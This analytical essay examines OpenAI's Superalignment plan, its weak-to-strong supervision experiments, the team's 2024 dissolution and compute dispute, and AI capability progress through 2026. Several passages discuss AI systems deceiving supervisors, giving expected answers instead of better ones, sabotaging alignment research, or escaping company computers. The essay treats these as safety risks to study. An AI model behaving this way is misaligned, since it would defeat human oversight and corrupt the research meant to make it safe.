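The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The team tested them on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost all of these tests, but the margin varied widely.

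| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best improvement tested |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About 25% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, by letting the student overrule its supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, above 40% at best when the models were close in size | Clearly higher, by going through models of intermediate size |
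| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points higher, by first training the student on the chatbot conversations |

The best result on language questions came from changing what the student learns from. In ordinary training its target is the supervisor's label. The team replaced this with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

For example, the supervisor might give an answer a 30% chance of being correct, while the student judges it correct, which counts as 1. With α at 0.75, the highest value the team used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so training mostly reinforces the student's own judgement. With this method, a GPT-2-level supervisor could train GPT-4 to perform almost as well as GPT-3.5. However, the researchers had arranged the data so that about half the answers were "yes", and they used this fact to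 set the student's verdicts. Such information is rarely available for real problems.

The chess experiment tested the idea of aligning models one step at a time. A small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, and the largest model did better than when the small model trained it directly. This result supports that part of the plan, but the same method helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

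Reward modelling matters most for alignment because developers use reward models to train chatbots to behave as people want. It was also the task on which student models learned least from weak supervision. The team concluded, as it had predicted in July, that human feedback alone would probably work poorly for superhuman models. It called its methods proofs of concept and did not recommend relying on them.

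### Would it work with people and a superintelligence?

OpenAI named two ways its experiment was probably too easy. First, GPT-4 has had little practice at predicting what a small model would say, so it's fairly bad at copying a small model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller students did. A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. It might then learn to give the answers its supervisors expect, even when it could work out better ones.

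The team tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the method that lets the student overrule its supervisor. So the encouraging results depend heavily on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to copy, and people's mistakes may be easier to copy.

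The second problem is that the models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well. Their training data probably included some of the science questions in some form. A superintelligence would have few or no examples of superhuman work to learn from, so its best abilities might be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly addresses this, because its student model had not been trained on any labelled images before the experiment and still outperformed its supervisor.

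More training can also make a student worse. When the gap between the two models was large, the student often improved at first and then declined as it began to learn its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the right moment would help, but the researchers could identify it only by checking the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later derived mathematical limits on the student's errors. These limits depend mainly on how good the weak model is and on what the training rewards. The paper also warns against training the student for too long.

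Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, AI agents raised it from 0.23 to 0.97 on a set of chat data. The experiment still had one model supervising another, although its result would have looked like a solution in 2023. Leike has since said that researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

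The team's other public work was mostly on oversight and interpretability. It released the code for the weak-to-strong experiments, and in March 2024 it released a tool for tracing why a small language model produces a particular word. Several papers came out after OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. In one, researchers broke down GPT-4's internal activity into millions of patterns, some of which people could interpret. In another, researchers trained a model to help people find bugs in code written by ChatGPT.

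### Does the AI researcher have to be aligned already?

The most common objection to the plan is that it may be circular. An AI that can do alignment research has to be creative, good at planning and very knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* argues that such a system is a form of AGI and carries similar risks. The plan therefore works only if aligning the AI researcher is easier than aligning AGI in general.

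Leike thought it was easier, because the researcher could do valuable work without long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole project. Leike agreed, but said developers could describe the wider aim in the instructions and reward the model only for the quality of each suggestion, not for how a four-year project turned out. Training would then be less likely to make it pursue long-term aims of its own.

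This answers part of the objection. A model that performs short tasks is probably safer than one trained to achieve a distant goal by any means. But the more of the research people hand over, the more the combined system has to plan, and Leike wanted to hand over almost all of it. He also admitted that nobody knew whether models would acquire useful or dangerous skills first. The team planned to compare the two, for instance by measuring how well a model could deceive people or escape from the company's computers.

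The weak-to-strong paper lists several assumptions behind the plan. The most important is that models pretrained only on text will not already be deceptive. As a reason to expect this, Leike told Filan that such models learn simple patterns first, and that imitating a person with long-term goals is one of the most complicated patterns in the text. The paper does not claim that the assumption is true by default, and says that testing it is important. If the assumption is false, the first automated researcher could sabotage the work from the start.

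### Could people check its work?

People also have to recognise good alignment research when the AI produces it. Leike argued that judging work is usually easier than doing it. It's much easier to choose a good smartphone than to build one, and reviewing a scientific paper takes far less time than writing it. He thought that having AI do the research and people only judge it would be enough to speed up progress.

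*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* accepts that judging alignment research may be easier than producing it, but points out that judging it is still difficult. Leike largely agreed, telling Wiblin that peer review is imperfect and that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades. His comparison shows only that checking takes less effort than creating, so people could still be too bad at checking for the plan to work.

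The smartphone example also leaves out deception. A buyer can find out whether a phone works by using it for a week, but an alignment method might work on every model that people can test and then fail on the first one capable of hiding its intentions. The volume of work adds to the risk. If the AI produces 10,000 results, one in a hundred has a dangerous flaw, and reviewers catch 95% of those, five dangerous results get through. Even one might cause a failure if OpenAI used it to align the next model.

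Leike replied that scalable oversight and the other tools are meant for checking at this scale. AI would do most of the checking, and people would look at what it flagged. The plan therefore depends on solving a smaller version of the alignment problem first. The smaller problem could be much easier, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but if the oversight tools fail, little else in the plan can make up for them.

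### Would it speed up dangerous AI as well?

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also help build more powerful AI. Leike told Filan that alignment would gain more if both fields benefited equally, because it had far fewer researchers. That is true if each field gets the same number of AI researchers. If 100 people worked on alignment and 1,000 on making AI more capable, adding 10,000 AI researchers to each field would give alignment 101 times as many workers as before and the other field 11 times as many. But if AI instead made everybody ten times as productive, both fields would speed up tenfold and alignment would gain no more than the other field. Since AI researchers run on chips, the outcome would depend largely on how companies divided their compute.

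When Wiblin asked for the best argument against the plan, Leike said that automated research might come too late, after people had to solve many of the problems themselves. But he said the team would do much the same work anyway, because better oversight and interpretability would be useful even if no automated researcher was ever built. Much of the research would therefore keep its value if the team missed its deadline, which is one of the plan's strengths.

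Leike worried most about not knowing how well aligned a system was. He thought nobody would release a model that everyone could see was dangerous. He described a harder case to Filan, in which a company has a model that is probably safe, a few experts are still concerned, and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. The company waits a week, then another, but the experts' tests remain inconclusive and the pressure to release the model grows. Better measurements would help, but someone at the company would still have to be willing and able to say no. Leike told Wiblin that the final decision at OpenAI belonged to the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and that the board could refuse to release a model even if there was a commercial reason to go ahead.

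## Why was the Superalignment team dissolved, and what did that signal?

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team on 17 May 2024, a little over ten months into a four-year project. Both of its leaders had resigned three days earlier. Leike said that the company was putting products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI said it was moving the work into its other research teams. The closure seems inconsistent with the forecast, because a company that thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade would have strong reason to keep such a team.

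### From the board crisis to the resignations

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Sutskever, a board member who also led Superalignment with Leike, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever announced that he "deeply regretted" his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several others who had voted against Altman then left the board.

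The quarrel was older than the team. In May 2026 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. By the time of the vote, he confirmed, he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That takes the conflict back to November 2022 or earlier, some eight months before he signed the July announcement. His 2023 memo to the board accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same hearing. He said he later supported Altman's return to save the company from destruction. (The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).)

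These complaints were mainly about honesty. Sutskever testified that a company whose executives lack correct information cannot reach any grand goal, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The complaints also concerned safety because the board depended on Altman for its information. Natasha McCauley, who resigned from the board after Altman's return, testified that its members doubted they could trust what he told them, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

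Sutskever never came back to work. According to some reports, he led Superalignment from home, but *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team who denied this and said he had no access to its work after November and no part in directing it. Leike therefore ran the team without him for about six months.

On 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and he praised its leaders by name. Within hours, Leike posted only "I resigned".

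Some reports give a later date for Leike's resignation. Kahn's article, published the following week, dates the announcement to Friday 17 May. That can't be right, because Hetzner (2024) had already quoted the two-word post on Wednesday morning in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. VentureBeat also put both departures on the same day. An Associated Press story, published by Manila Bulletin as *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'* (2024), correctly reports that Leike resigned early in the week and gave his reasons on Friday. The confusion probably comes from the Friday posts. In one, included in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike wrote that the day before had been his last at the company.

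That same Friday, OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it had dissolved the team (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit*, 2024). Managers told the roughly 25 remaining staff that they would move to other parts of the company. Gizmodo (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models.

### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

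Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had for months been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for compute.

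Leike complained that OpenAI was moving towards very powerful systems without preparing for them, but he did not accuse anyone of having lost faith in the forecast. He wrote that getting "incredibly serious about the implications of AGI" was long overdue, and urged his former colleagues to "feel the AGI", a company catchphrase for taking the prospect seriously.

Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account, and he gave up an executive post to make it public. That makes it more credible, even though any head of research wants more compute and he had just lost an argument about it. Criticism could also cost departing staff money, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back their vested shares if they spoke against it. After the news site Vox exposed the clause that week, Altman said that he had not known about it, that OpenAI had never used it and that he would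 have it removed. The clause is a reason to give less weight to Sutskever's friendly farewell, though he may well have meant it. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to WIRED.

Altman answered Leike within hours, agreeing that "we have a lot more to do". The next day he and Brockman published a longer reply, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They said they did not yet know when their models would reach the company's safety bar for release, and that a delay would be acceptable. They also wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was building and spend less on theories about how to make much stronger ones safe. If so, OpenAI had changed its approach, because it had created Superalignment to work on systems that did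 not exist yet.

### What happened to the 20%?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to Kahn's six sources, the team received far less than that, through an ordinary allocation that the company reviewed each quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI replied to Kahn. The team still produced its weak-to-strong paper, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back more ambitious ideas.

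Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had received only 1 to 2% of the company's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

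The article also says that Altman had talked of endowing a prize for alignment research, but in the spring of 2023 he dropped the idea and argued for a team inside the company. He then promised the team compute potentially worth more than a billion dollars. "It was a pretty effective retention tool," Leike told the magazine. OpenAI disputes the claim that it kept its better hardware for work that made money.

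OpenAI maintains that it has kept the promise. In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman in a letter whether the company still planned to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that it did and that the commitment had always covered safety work throughout the company, not just one team's, NDTV reported. Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

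Kwon had a point, since in the July 2023 announcement OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But superintelligence alignment is much narrower than safety, which also includes stopping today's chatbots from explaining how to make weapons. OpenAI has to do that work anyway if it wants to sell its chatbots, so widening the purpose made the promise far easier to keep. Altman's version also left out the words "secured to date", so a reader could take it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's current compute, which had presumably grown a lot by then.

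The amount was as unclear as the purpose. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. The team might get a fifth of the July 2023 compute in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 to 2% for three years and most of its allocation in the fourth. The table shows how many units of compute the team would get under each interpretation if OpenAI had 100 units a year in July 2023 and tripled its total every year. The team's share of the company's total is in brackets.

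| Year | Company total | A fifth of 2023 compute every year | The fifth spread over four years | Most of it in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) |

Even on the most generous interpretation, the team's share of compute falls below 1% by the fourth year. Over the whole period it is 80 units out of 4,000, or 2%. The promise was therefore much smaller than the "20% of its compute" that many people remember.

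The team still seems to have received too little. If OpenAI's compute was tripling every year, it would have grown about 2.5-fold between July 2023 and May 2024. A share of 1 to 2% would have provided 1 to 2 units a year at the start and 2.5 to 5 at the end. That is at most a quarter of the 20 units in the generous interpretation, and it reaches the 5 units in the evenly spread interpretation only at the very end, if at all. Old chips would have made the share worth less. If the promise allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute to the last year, nobody can say before July 2027 that OpenAI has broken it.

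The team was asking for more chips than it got, and Murati's reported answer doesn't fit a delayed schedule, since she could have told Leike that his compute was coming later. Waiting would still have made some sense, because the research plan needed most of its compute late, to run huge numbers of automated alignment researchers, and a team of 25 people might have had trouble using a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first year.

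Chips were scarce throughout the company in 2023, so the refusals alone don't prove that managers singled out safety research. But a fixed share is meant to protect a team during such a shortage.

### Had OpenAI's leaders stopped believing the dates?

If Altman and his colleagues had closed the team because they had decided that superintelligence was far away, they would probably have pushed back their predicted dates or talked about the subject less.

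After dissolving the team, OpenAI kept developing more capable models and predicting superintelligence. On 28 May 2024, eleven days after the closure, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had started training its next frontier model and expected it to bring "the next level of capabilities on our path to AGI". In September, Altman said superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away. In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He thought systems that could work out new insights were likely in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. By December 2025, he was almost certain that superintelligence would arrive within ten years.

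Public optimism helps a company raise money, so it is imperfect evidence of what its leaders think in private. But people who had left in protest also thought OpenAI was getting close to AGI. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who quit in April 2024, was not trying to help the company find investors, and he believed it was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

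OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about how hard alignment is. *The Gentle Singularity* still puts solving the alignment problem first on its list of things to do, but its example of misalignment is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their better judgement. The July 2023 announcement, by contrast, had warned of human extinction. Altman also told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI ...", according to Tech Brew. Someone who expects to make each new model safe by testing it has little use for a team that prepares for models several generations away, even if those models may come soon.

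This would explain the closure without any change in the dates, and it fits Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike. There is little evidence for it, though, and if the two did become more relaxed about alignment, it didn't last. By November 2026 they were warning that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might be beyond human control.

### Did products come first?

Leike's explanation was that OpenAI put products first even though it expected very powerful AI. If he was right, we would expect the team to have been short of compute regardless of who sat on the board, and other groups working on long-term risks to have fared badly too.

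Both things happened, at least roughly. The reported 1 to 2% is hard to explain otherwise for a company that had called the problem one of the most important of our time. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in the Musk trial that during her years there the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether AI development needed massive amounts of compute, she agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer contrasts oddly with Leike's, since his whole plan was to use compute to solve alignment.

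OpenAI later closed or rearranged several other safety teams:

| Team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Studying the risks of AGI and how to reduce them | Closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Disbanded in early 2026, after about 16 months |
| Safety Systems | Aligning current models and testing them for dangerous abilities | Placed under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026, as its head, Johannes Heidecke, left |
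| Preparedness | Judging whether models posed catastrophic risks | Disbanded in July 2026 according to the *Financial Times*, which OpenAI denies |

Not all of these count equally. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group of seven people who promoted the company's mission, so its end says little about alignment research. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". AGI Readiness is the closest parallel, because it too was concerned with systems that OpenAI had not built yet. (Campbell recalled hearing at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would also close. The reports from May 2024 show that it had already gone.)

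Whether OpenAI split up its Preparedness team is disputed. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to the head of safety. The statement now appears at the top of The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff have divided the work by subject, but they disagree on whether what remains is a team.

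OpenAI also reorganises often. Twelve executives left in the first eight months of 2026, and the company shut down Sora, its video app, so closing the Superalignment team does not necessarily mean that OpenAI singled out safety work. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold, which shows that the company does not always put products first. But that decision came more than two years after Superalignment closed, under different managers and much more outside pressure, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI valued in 2024.

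The word "products" may also be too narrow, because the team competed for chips with researchers who were trying to make models more capable. No public figures show how much of OpenAI's compute went to running ChatGPT and how much to building its successors, but both uses left less for Leike's team.

The law professor Peter Salib took Leike's side that week in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He considered whether the team had become unnecessary, either because OpenAI had solved alignment or because it had found that it could never build anything dangerous. He convincingly rejected this on the grounds that Sutskever and Leike were outstanding engineers who could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable. He also argued that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, so people who feared AI would leave only if the company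 had clearly abandoned the subject. This is less convincing, because Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive and had been away for six months, which is reason enough to leave. Leike could do the same research elsewhere, and had joined Anthropic by the end of the month.

### Was it the fight over Altman?

Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments about compute. On this view, the board crisis doomed Superalignment because the team lost his protection. If so, the team should have done well until the crisis in November 2023 and badly afterwards.

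Losing Sutskever may explain why the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute grew worse, and probably explains why the team ended when it did, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had given the team so little in the first place. Five sources said the trouble got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, while a sixth insisted it had been there from the start. Both accounts can be true, and none of the six thought the team had ever received anything close to the 20% of compute OpenAI had promised it, even in the four and a half months before the crisis, when Sutskever was chief scientist, a board member and apparently on good terms with Altman.

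It also doesn't explain what happened to AGI Readiness, which Sutskever did not lead. The crisis could still have affected that team through the board. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Kokotajlo said the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal" for him, although he had already been worried about the company's culture.

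The conflict and the preference for products may therefore be parts of one explanation. In the comments on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of that week's events, one reader suggested that OpenAI contained factions with different priorities, and that Superalignment came about because the safety faction wanted it and Altman's side wanted it too, or at least tolerated it. Another replied that if Altman's side could drive out the safety faction, its motives were the only ones that mattered.

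Leike's "retention tool" remark fits this account. A company that starts a team partly to keep certain people has less reason to continue it once they have gone. It would also have had less reason to give the team scarce chips after November, when one of the team's two leaders had stopped coming to work. But a team that helps retain researchers can also do good research, and Leike plainly took the work seriously. WIRED reports that Sutskever still told the court in 2026 that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term".

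Both men kept working on the same problem elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the research programme, including weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says that its first product will be a safe superintelligence and that it will release nothing else before then. Their choices make it very unlikely that they left because they had stopped believing in superintelligence or in the need to align it. But these choices don't help decide between the other explanations, since both men might have done the same after losing either a power struggle or an argument about priorities.

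### Was the work better done inside other teams?

OpenAI said that alignment research belonged with the rest of its research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun this change "weeks ago", which would mean before the resignations. If so, Leike may have resigned partly because his team was already being dissolved. However, OpenAI had an obvious motive to make a sudden closure look planned, and no other report from that week confirms the earlier start.

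There is a reasonable case for integrating safety researchers into other teams. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping Superalignment apart from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake, partly because it could set the two groups against each other. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model can also find problems before it is finished. Google and Meta had reorganised in a similar way. Critics argue that only a dedicated team can make sure safety work gets resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment's history weakens that argument, because it was a dedicated team with two senior leaders and a public promise of compute, and it still didn't get enough. But that history also raises doubts about OpenAI's approach, because the researchers were moving into an organisation whose managers had been turning down their requests.

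If integration was the real purpose, most of the researchers should have stayed and continued their work with at least as much support as before. Some did. Kokotajlo said friends of his had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and several Superalignment papers came out after the team closed. OpenAI's list of *Research and releases* still includes work on monitoring its models and detecting misalignment.

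Many others left, however. Schulman, who had taken over the research in May, was gone by late August. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had about 30 people working on the safety of AGI before the departures of 2024 and about 16 after them. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and his count covers more than one team, but the departures of named researchers can be checked. Of the twelve researchers who wrote the weak-to-strong paper, four had left by the time the team closed. Lead author Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left by the end of August, bringing the total to seven in under nine months.

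A small incident from 2026 also counts against the company's account. When the New Yorker writers asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety, a representative seemed confused and answered, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confusion is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees. Still, if the work had spread throughout OpenAI's research, a spokesperson would probably have been able to name someone who did it.

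OpenAI used the same reasoning when it reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. That could be an advantage, but a safety group that reports to the head of research has less power to delay a launch than one that reports separately. Leike had worried in 2023 about commercial pressure on this kind of decision.

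Integration probably explains how OpenAI closed the team better than it explains why. It kept some of the research going but did not retain most of the people behind the team's main result, and nobody has shown that the work got more compute afterwards.

### Priorities and timing

Superalignment's shortage of compute is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the team's closure. Companies merge teams for many reasons, and a merger can even help the work. But in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI's managers repeatedly had to decide who would get scarce chips, and by nearly every account they gave Superalignment a small share and refused it more. Those decisions show fairly clearly that aligning superintelligence ranked below other uses of compute. This doesn't mean OpenAI had given up on safety in general, since it continued to fund and staff that work.

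The closure is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders still believed the forecast. Leaders who expected superintelligence soon might protect the team preparing for it, but they might also want every available chip for building it before their rivals do. In October 2026 Altman was still telling staff that OpenAI could not risk falling behind. If, to use invented numbers, leaders who still believed the forecast had a 30% chance of closing the team within a year, and leaders who had stopped believing it had a 45% chance, the closure would move an observer only from even odds to 60 to 40 in favour of lost belief. Altman's increasingly confident statements since then should move that observer back.

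The broken or postponed compute pledge affects how much weight the original forecast deserves. In July 2023 an outsider could reasonably have taken the 20% as a sign that OpenAI meant what it said about "this decade", because few companies would set aside chips worth a billion dollars for a problem they thought was a century away. If Murati was right that the commitment was never realistic, OpenAI was giving up much less than it seemed to, and the pledge is weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed. There is better evidence of what the two men who signed the announcement believed, since both kept working on the problem after leaving OpenAI.

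## How close had AI come to the forecast by December 2026?

The forecast could come true through any company's AI, whatever OpenAI did with its own safety team. By December 2026, three and a half of the ten years had passed. AI was already doing many well-defined office tasks at least as well as experienced professionals, and it was ahead of most experts in parts of mathematics and computer security. It was much weaker at work that can't be checked automatically. How close it had come to matching the output of one of the largest corporations depends mostly on how one measures output.

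### Office work

The broadest comparison of AI with professionals is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and wrote answers to them. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's answer with the human one, without knowing which was which.

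In the first results, reported by CoinGeek, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or drawing 47% of its comparisons with professionals, while OpenAI's GPT-5 won or drew 38.8%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. These scores count draws, but the forecast was that AI would exceed experts. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 53% of its comparisons, so it was still behind the professionals. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless at least 41.8% of its comparisons were draws (100 − 2 × 29.1), which seems unlikely. AI therefore probably overtook the professionals on this test in the last months of 2025.

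The scores partly reflect presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude's answers looked best, while GPT-5 was more accurate and often lost because of its formatting. GDPval also gives the model complete instructions and asks for a single piece of work. It hardly tests a lawyer's ability to find out what the client really wants, notice when the facts change and take the blame for mistakes.

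### How long a task can AI finish?

The research nonprofit METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do each task against the clock, and then AI agents attempt it. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

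P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the "time horizon" at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 3 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.53. At that value, the model would finish a 40-hour task about 37% of the time, but it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it has too few very short tasks, so the nine-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. Still, it suggests that a model that can sometimes do two days' work may be far from one that a company can leave unsupervised.

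GPT-4, the best model when OpenAI's leaders made their forecast, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra's horizon had reached about a working week by November 2026, some 600 times longer, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. METR had to add longer tasks to measure this, because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November update.

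The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if those human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

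The 600-fold increase may also overstate the progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at the easy end of that range, so some of the later growth required little improvement in ability.

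Even a week-long horizon does not mean AI can do a week of an employee's job. METR compares its agents with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear rules for success. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

### Mathematics and computer security

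On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checkers.

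In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new related result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that in November Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof shows what a very good mathematician can do with Claude, but not how far Claude would have got alone. This hardly matters for the ten-year forecast, because the threshold is expert skill and few professional mathematicians could have supplied either Alpöge's or Claude's part of the argument.

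Other results point the same way. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. The ARC-AGI-3 score may owe a lot to custom adaptation. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, which seems to be about the same test, reports a near-perfect score only with such adaptation.

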